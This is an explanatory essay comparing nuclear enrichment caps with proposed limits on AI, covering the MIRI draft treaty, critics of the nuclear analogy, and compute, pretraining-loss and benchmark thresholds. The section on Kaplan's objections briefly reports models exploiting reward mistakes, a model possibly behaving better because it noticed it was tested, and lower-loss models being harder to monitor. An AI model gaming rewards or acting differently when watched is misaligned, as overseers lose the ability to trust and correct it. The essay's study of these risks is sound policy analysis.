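A cap on training compute would not limit capability for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match one trained today with about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP (3^5 × 10^24). To keep capability at the same level, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft requires any oversight. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter.

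Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. An approach unlike present methods might need far less still.

For these reasons, the draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Training above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

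The 1946 consultants faced the same problem. They expected the technology to keep advancing and wanted an authority expert enough to move the line as it did. The MIRI draft lets officials change the thresholds, immediately in an emergency, but it is mainly meant to stop the technology from advancing. That would be harder to enforce than a rule about nuclear plants, because a new algorithm can start as an idea in one person's head.

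The draft makes exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. *Article IV* of a companion version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also names medical technology and safety evaluations. There, a two-thirds vote of the governing council could allow training above 10^24 FLOP for such purposes. All the figures are provisional, and the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describe them as guesses.

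Even this proposal is a compromise. It would keep the chips in data centres that inspectors monitor, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that seized its own chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would be closer to zero enrichment, and could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. The draft stops short of this to preserve the use of existing AI, so it depends on inspecting equipment under national control, which the 1946 consultants thought could never be enough.

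### The cost of a lower line

The main objection to all these proposals is that a lower line gives up more of the benefits and is harder to get governments to accept. In the nuclear case, a lower line can give up little. The UAE wanted electricity, and it could have reactors without making the fuel itself. The 1946 plan also kept most of the benefits, because the international authority would do the dangerous work for everyone. The consultants expected that each kilowatt from a "safe" reactor would require about one more from a dangerous reactor, which the authority would run.

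An AI limit has no such arrangement. A country that wants a more capable model for scientific research cannot buy one abroad if nobody may train it. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, possibly for decades. They consider this worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thought the risk was far smaller, or expected clear warning signs first, would have good reason to prefer a higher limit.

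Saudi Arabia is the best recent evidence of the second drawback. In 2008 it agreed in a preliminary arrangement with the United States not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies. But according to the Arms Control Association (2026), it then refused for more than a decade to give up enrichment and reprocessing in a full agreement. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did, and its energy minister said in 2023 that it planned to develop the entire fuel cycle, partly for export.

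The United States gave way in the agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, which opens a path to Saudi enrichment of up to 20%. Secretary of State Marco Rubio co-signed the memorandum that accompanied the agreement to Congress, although as a senator he had co-written a bill that would have made renouncing enrichment a condition of any such deal.

Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that a two-year study must first examine whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If so, one option is for Americans to build and run the plant without sharing the technology with the Saudis. If not, Saudi Arabia could reportedly still pursue enrichment after ten years. President Trump wrote after the signing that "there will be no enrichment of material", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign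 civil nuclear energy deal*, but he did not explain how that fitted the agreement's text. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will take effect in December 2026.

The concession may also weaken the UAE's commitment. In a 2009 agreement, the United States promised the UAE terms no worse than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so the UAE now has grounds to ask for the same path to enrichment.

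Other governments have resisted too, and met President Bush's 2004 fuel offer with suspicion. The UAE accepted a lower line when it had no enrichment plant to close and wanted foreign help with its first reactors. By contrast, the MIRI draft would require the United States and China to stop work that their leading companies are already doing. That makes them more like the Soviet Union in 1946, which was asked to abandon a programme it expected to succeed.

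Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent. They say the drawback of going slowly is that AI hardware will keep spreading and become harder to track.

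## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Many specialists in arms control and technology policy think nuclear history is a poor guide to limiting AI, although supporters of both high and low limits use it as one. These specialists argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make it harder to control. Some of their objections apply to borrowing any nuclear institution, while others apply specifically to an intermediate limit. The objections to an intermediate limit matter more here, because someone could accept all the general ones and still favour a cap on AI.

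### A general-purpose technology

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) starts from the range of things AI can do. Splitting the atom matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology that people can apply in almost any industry, and most of its uses will be commercial. AI may make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so does having more people with physics doctorates, and governments don't regulate doctorates the way they regulate weapons.

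Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the same point about individual models in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate mode for peaceful use.

This is a strong objection to a treaty covering all AI. It is weaker against the narrower ban that Katzke and Futerman prefer, because people who want to ban superintelligence mostly fear that its makers would lose control of it, whatever they built it to do.

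### Companies in the lead

Governments built the first nuclear bombs and have kept exclusive control of the material in weapons programmes, but AI comes mostly from companies. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable where more than 60 specialists discussed this difference. Participants doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the non-proliferation system. Several also objected to Washington's habit of citing the Manhattan Project, because the US government is not the main builder of AI and cannot manage it through secrecy or direct control.

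Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, gives examples of AI development being compared to the Manhattan Project. A 2024 report to the US Congress recommended a similar programme to reach advanced AI first, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons still finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people.

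The harm would come about differently, though, because it would depend on what other people did with the model. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

Private companies' lead in AI makes an agreement harder to negotiate, since they would have commercial reasons to lobby for a higher limit. But a treaty could still cover them. Klyman and Piliero themselves cite the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

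### The lack of a Hiroshima

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI has caused no comparable disaster. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It might instead spread through economies and armed forces as electricity and aviation did, with effects that build up over many years.

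*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter, the climate disaster that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. It warns that equating AI with a sudden attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, thinks this objection relies on a false picture of the 1940s. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time believed they could not prevent the spread. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does to policymakers now, and governments took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority.

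The dates support her argument. Negotiators failed to agree on the Baruch Plan when memories of Hiroshima were fresh, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only in 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that the treaty became possible once each superpower could devastate the other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb from other countries. If this explanation is right, an AI agreement needs a common interest more than a disaster. Boudreaux and colleagues do not think the major powers have a common interest yet, because those powers lack a shared idea of what stability in AI would mean.

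### Software that anyone can copy

The ease of copying software matters more directly for an intermediate line. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition. Horowitz and Kahn think AI chips do not, although a few companies dominate the supply. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China despite US controls, and Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and people can copy technical knowledge without limit.

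Klyman and Piliero are less pessimistic about hardware. They consider the need for finite physical inputs an important similarity between nuclear technology and AI, and say the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. They worry more about what happens after training, because a company can do very little to stop an openly released model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

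How much these objections matter depends on what a treaty is for. Horowitz and Kahn argue that controlling any small group of companies or machines would not be worthwhile if the aim were to limit AI's "consequential uses". But a ban on superintelligence would leave most of those uses alone and focus on the few projects at the frontier.

Copying is a more serious problem for a limit set just below superintelligence. If a company released a permitted human-level model, groups around the world could copy it and would have a starting point for building something stronger. Reactor fuel also shortens the path to a bomb, but a supplier can give each tonne to only one recipient.

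Klyman and Piliero conclude that it will be "next to impossible" to keep finished models from spreading or being misused, so they argue for regulating behaviour instead of the technology. The same difficulty could equally be a reason to stop dangerous models before anybody trains them, which is why MIRI wants an early limit.

### Value that rises by degrees

A first nuclear weapon, even an old and crude one, has immediate and enormous consequences for how other countries treat its owner, so Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary. AI's value is continuous, like that of engines or aircraft carriers, because it depends on how well a particular version performs.

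The most damaging objection to an intermediate limit on AI may be that governments would always have a reason to want it a little higher, wherever they first set it. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have all the nuclear electricity it wants, but if it stops AI at a fixed level, it gives up the next improvement, which would have helped its companies, hospitals and army.

Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception: superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case its value would be binary too. They consider this idea ambiguous and unproven, and note that AI short of superintelligence would still be strategically valuable. Many people who expect a race to superintelligence assume such an advantage. If they are right, a limit just below superintelligence would fall at a jump in value, as the ban on bombs does. If value keeps rising smoothly, there would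 be no obvious place to set the limit, although a rival who crossed it slightly would also gain less.

The nuclear case is also partly a matter of degree. Fuhrmann's work on latent capability describes countries that hope to get some of a bomb's deterrent value without building one.

Even a sudden jump might not be obvious to outsiders. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda recalls that American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. Analysts still disagreed about whether a bomb had caused them, and President Truman apparently remained doubtful for years. Panda thinks news of a comparable breakthrough in AI might also take time to spread.

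### Whether nuclear technology has a hard line

Klyman and Piliero argue that non-proliferation is much easier than controlling AI because "hard lines" separate peaceful nuclear work from military work. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, and they say producing either has no peaceful purpose. On their view, AI has no such division, so a treaty would have nowhere to set a limit.

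The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than proponents of the comparison claim. Weapons-grade uranium and reprocessing both have civilian uses, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

Röhrlich's broader answer is that governments create the line between a technology's harmful and beneficial uses, rather than finding it in the technology itself. They negotiate it politically, legally and technically, and revise it as they learn. Most proliferation crises, she writes, "centered around opposing views of where the line is". Governments adopted the nuclear rules that enough countries would accept, and these were not always the most foolproof.

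The history of enrichment fits her account well. The limits that governments have proposed or accepted since 1946 range from no national enrichment to the 20% now in prospect for Saudi Arabia. These differences came from the bargains governments made, since the physics of uranium stayed the same.

So the lack of a natural boundary in AI does not rule out a legal one, but it would make the bargaining harder because negotiators would also disagree about how much compute is dangerous. Panda sums up the difference in his Federation of American Scientists paper as "fissile material is not compute." The IAEA could use physics to work out, mostly in advance, how much material a bomb requires.

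Röhrlich's argument should also worry supporters of an AI limit. If countries quarrelled so often over a nuclear limit they could describe in percentages and kilograms, they would probably quarrel more over an AI limit whose meaning experts dispute.

### Other models for governing AI

Most of these critics want AI regulated, but by other means. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely available technologies. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks.

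Klyman and Piliero would limit what countries do with AI rather than what they possess. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to a similar limit in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave notice of dangerous naval manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could give similar notice of large training runs.

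Rules like these suit a technology whose owner decides how to use it, but they would be less effective for a system its owner could not control, because the owner could not reliably keep a promise to use it responsibly.

The right historical precedent may depend on the kind of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. These technologies differ in the resources a developer needs, how serious the risks are and whether people agree about them, whether governments can control a physical asset, and whether the main users are public or private. Vermeer draws the following matches from this comparison.

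| Kind of AI | Suitable model |
|---|---|
| Serious risk of broad harm, costly to acquire and use, with physical assets that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Minimal risk | The internet |
| Great risk, but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |

Vermeer advises caution about following the example of encryption for AI that is both risky and easy to obtain.

Superintelligence would belong in the first row as long as building it took enormous data centres. If better algorithms made it cheap to build, it would move to the third row, and a treaty modelled on nuclear control would no longer suit it.

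### Useful despite the differences

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, gives the fullest defence of studying nuclear history for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined the two subjects, and followed up the references. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that either discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, or made no recommendations.

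The 43 remaining studies fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list. Her main finding is that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

- **Concepts.** Nuclear strategy has well-developed theories of deterrence and stability. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any country from seeking dominance through superintelligence.
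- **Warnings.** Failures are informative too. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project suggests that secrecy would not buy much time for safety research.
- **Imagination.** Statesmen seriously considered international ownership of atomic energy in the 1940s, which makes it easier to discuss equally drastic ideas for AI.

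The differences between AI and nuclear technology can even make the comparison more useful as a warning, because a researcher who works out why an "IAEA for AI" would fail learns something about what to build instead. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, for example, Panda (2026) doubts that compute resembles uranium but still thinks people designing checks on AI can learn from the long effort to verify nuclear agreements.

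Hatz's method limits what we can conclude from her finding. She left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so she mostly selected researchers who already thought the comparison worthwhile. She shows how they use it, but nobody can test their advice because no AI treaty exists.

Her defence also gives little direct support to a line drawn between human-level AI and superintelligence. She distinguishes her three uses from direct policy transfer, which she says would require the technologies to be closely similar. Capping AI below superintelligence because governments have capped enrichment below weapons grade is a direct transfer, so its supporters need to show that AI resembles uranium in the respects that made enrichment limits enforceable.

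## What can be measured and capped

Inspectors can enforce an enrichment limit because they can measure enrichment. People who want to limit AI have proposed measuring the compute that goes into a model, its pretraining loss, or its scores on ability tests.

### Why enrichment suits a legal limit

An inspector checks a plant's output by taking a few grams of uranium hexafluoride and sending them to a laboratory. A mass spectrometer sorts the atoms by weight and measures the share of uranium-235 to within a small fraction of a percentage point. The result does not depend on who enriched the gas, which machines they used or what they meant to do with it.

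The enrichment percentage also helps determine how much uranium a bomb needs. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium metal can sustain a chain reaction once it weighs about 50 kg. At 20% enrichment the sphere has to weigh nearly 800 kg, and at 15% more than 1,300 kg. The amount grows without limit as enrichment falls towards 5 or 6%, and below that level no amount of the metal will explode.

Better know-how barely affects these figures. A new centrifuge makes 90% uranium cheaper to produce but doesn't change how the material behaves. Skilled designers can use less material by compressing it or surrounding it with a metal that reflects neutrons back in, but they cannot make a bomb out of ordinary reactor fuel.

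### How 20% became the limit

Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs at each level of enrichment, but governments had to choose where to set the limit. The United States settled on 20% in the mid-1950s, when it began exporting research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Its early agreements typically let a partner country hold up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20%. American officials later relaxed the rule and supplied many research reactors with weapons-grade fuel, but in 1978 they started helping operators convert to fuel below 20%.

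The IAEA's accounting makes the 20% line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium look sharper than it is. A significant quantity, the agency's measure of how much material could make one bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium but 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. That works out to 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20% enrichment and about 375 kg just below 20%, although the two materials are almost identical.

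In June 2024 five specialists argued in *Science* that the 20% limit is too high. R. Scott Kemp of MIT wrote *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* with Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Frank von Hippel and Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb. They defined high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, and concluded that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20%, so a country could build a bomb from some HALEU without enriching it further. The bomb would need hundreds of kilograms or more. Research reactors use only small amounts of HALEU, but a single power reactor could hold enough for a bomb. The specialists warned that a country with a stock of HALEU might be "only days away from a bomb".

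Kemp and colleagues suggested restricting power reactors to fuel enriched to less than 10% to 12%. They also urged the US Congress to have weapons laboratory experts review the question again.

Defenders of HALEU reply that such a bomb would be too heavy to be practical, which is also Holdren's view of uranium at about 20%. They add that a country able to make HALEU would find it easier to enrich the uranium further than to build a bomb from it. The second reply is convincing for a country with its own centrifuges but weaker for one that only buys the fuel, which is the case that worried Kemp and colleagues most. Weight would also matter less if the bomb were delivered by ship. The official threshold is still 20%, both at the IAEA and in the 2026 US agreement with Saudi Arabia.

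The HALEU dispute shows that experts can still disagree about a legal limit after seventy years of use. But their disagreement spans only about ten percentage points, and they could narrow it with calculations that the weapons laboratories know how to do.

### Training compute

Some laws already use training compute to identify frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

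In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. According to 机器之心, he added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10^25 FLOP.

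Compute lacks the fixed relation to capability that makes enrichment a useful measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured part of the change in that relation by combining each year's public training recipe with each year's public data. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, tiny by industry standards, they found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. An inspector who counted only operations would have missed both improvements.

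The forum user backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs, replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, which could well have used more than 10^26 operations. He also noted that the unit is ambiguous. Chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, so an hour on the same hardware can yield very different counts. A treaty could fix the unit with a conversion rule, but that would not account for better algorithms.

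### The proposal to cap pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is its average error on text that developers kept out of the training data:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given all the tokens before it)

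Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or about 2 in this example.

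*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly training a good predictor and then harnessing its intelligence by other methods. If that is right, loss should track general ability more closely than any collection of separate tests. Loss also takes longer to reach a ceiling than ordinary tests do, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. He expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements.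 They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Developers could then agree on a new limit and continue.

Unlike a ban on superintelligence, each limit would be temporary. The proposal is still the closest to an enrichment cap that a leading AI company has suggested, because it would stop development at a number on a continuous scale.

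Comparing companies would take some work, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that a common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic's models first. Anthropic's published figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is 0.237, far from the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model of roughly the same ability. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for tokens is not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an outside body could easily build a shared test set.

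### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve in reply. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

**Pretraining loss does not reflect later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures.

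| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A cap at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

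In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would miss. He adjusted the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models for differences in tokens. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models of the period. If the same pattern holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

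**Developers could make their loss look worse.** A company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or test the model on text formatted differently from what it has learned. Any of these can raise the measured loss with little effect on the finished model. The company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Faking a poor score on a capability test is harder, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors who could read the training code and data would catch crude tricks like this one. Honest changes of method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would be harder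 to judge.

**A cap could encourage riskier training.** If companies could not improve pretraining, they would rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous because a model under heavy reinforcement learning may learn to exploit mistakes in how its trainers award points. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also reports that four recent Claude models went through the later stages of training together, and those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. On an automated audit where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

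The evidence for the third objection is the thinnest. It comes from four models at one company, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely of them to notice it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was observed. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring systems to improve along with the models.

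Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights a related point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time under a cap to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues make the same criticism, because those methods could leak or cause a sudden jump in capability once someone lifted the cap. They still support the proposal because they think an imperfect standard is easier to improve than no standard.

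### Scores on capability tests

The purpose of a limit is to restrict what AI can do, but testing that directly may not be simple. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing test measures ability on a scale with equal intervals. Temperature has such a scale, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better.

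Scores on individual benchmarks also bunch together at the top. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, distinguished early models well, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 only 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

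score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known results.

Lewis objects that the choice of curve determines the intervals. If *α* is 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit the results about as well and would space the models differently. The benchmarks also change over time, since researchers design them to separate the models of the day. A steady rise in the index could reflect steady progress in AI, or progress at a changing rate that is hidden by changes in the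 tests.

Lewis thinks pretraining loss has the same weakness. He compares it to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Evidence since his August article supports him. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

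Lewis's argument is less of a problem for a legal limit than for forecasts of AI progress. To enforce a limit, officials only need to know whether a model is above or below it, and Lewis accepts that test scores usually rank models correctly. But because the intervals between scores are unequal, a regulator who knows that a model scores 10 points below the limit can't tell whether it would take a small improvement or an enormous one to reach it. With uranium, an inspector can calculate how much work it takes to get from 5% enrichment to 90%.

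### Uneven ability

Even ranking systems by capability fails when a system is far better at some tasks than at others, which makes "human level" hard to define. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The paper was five pages long, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

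A week earlier, Kelly and colleagues (2026) had released *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question, those five averaged 86%. Most of the mistakes came from misreading images. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use. The results still show that a system able to do original mathematics can make mistakes that an ordinary adult would not.

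The gap may also be growing in some areas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all of them weighted towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

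AI systems' uneven abilities make it hard to define in law which systems to restrict. If a law covered only systems that match people at every task, a dangerous system could remain legal because of one persistent weakness with images. A definition based on a "broad range" of tasks, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, may already cover existing models. Uranium doesn't pose this problem because whether it can explode depends almost entirely on its enrichment level.

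A narrower test would avoid some of these problems by measuring only the abilities relevant to the danger, above all the ability to do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI already performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. But the first measure depends on how a company uses its models, so a company could keep the figure low by holding back a model that could do far more.

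### The closest match to an enrichment level

Pretraining loss is the closest AI counterpart to enrichment level. Compute is more like separative work, the standard measure of the effort that goes into enriching uranium, because it measures what a developer puts in. Loss is a property of the resulting model. Better algorithms or cleaner data lower the loss even if compute stays the same, so a cap on loss would not need adjusting for each improvement in pretraining.

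The resemblance ends after pretraining. Nobody can make 5% enriched uranium more explosive without enriching it further, but reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable without changing its recorded pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models could plausibly become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Such models could then probably build still stronger systems without breaching the cap.

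Loss also lacks the fixed relation to danger that an enrichment level has. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Governments could set a treaty limit at a loss of 0.70 and verify compliance, but still not know whether superintelligence would appear above or below that limit.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable, and having independent auditors check the figures. This limit is easier to define, but it controls how fast a company moves and sets no level at which the company must stop.

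Combining several measures would catch more dangerous models, but negotiators would have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. The cautious rule would stop a model as soon as it crossed any limit. That would also stop some models that were not dangerous, and each company would have a reason to argue against whichever limit its own models were about to reach.

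## How much work separates the permitted level from the forbidden one

A cap on enrichment helps only if a country that breaks it still has a lot of work to do, so that other governments have time to react. Physicists can calculate that work precisely, and the result looks discouraging at first, because most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium reaches the level power stations need.

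### The arithmetic of enrichment

Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). The physicist Paul Dirac first treated the problem in 1941, according to *Separation Theory*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). He gave each batch of gas a value that depends on how far its isotopes have come apart. If a share *x* of the uranium is uranium-235, its value per kilogram is

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

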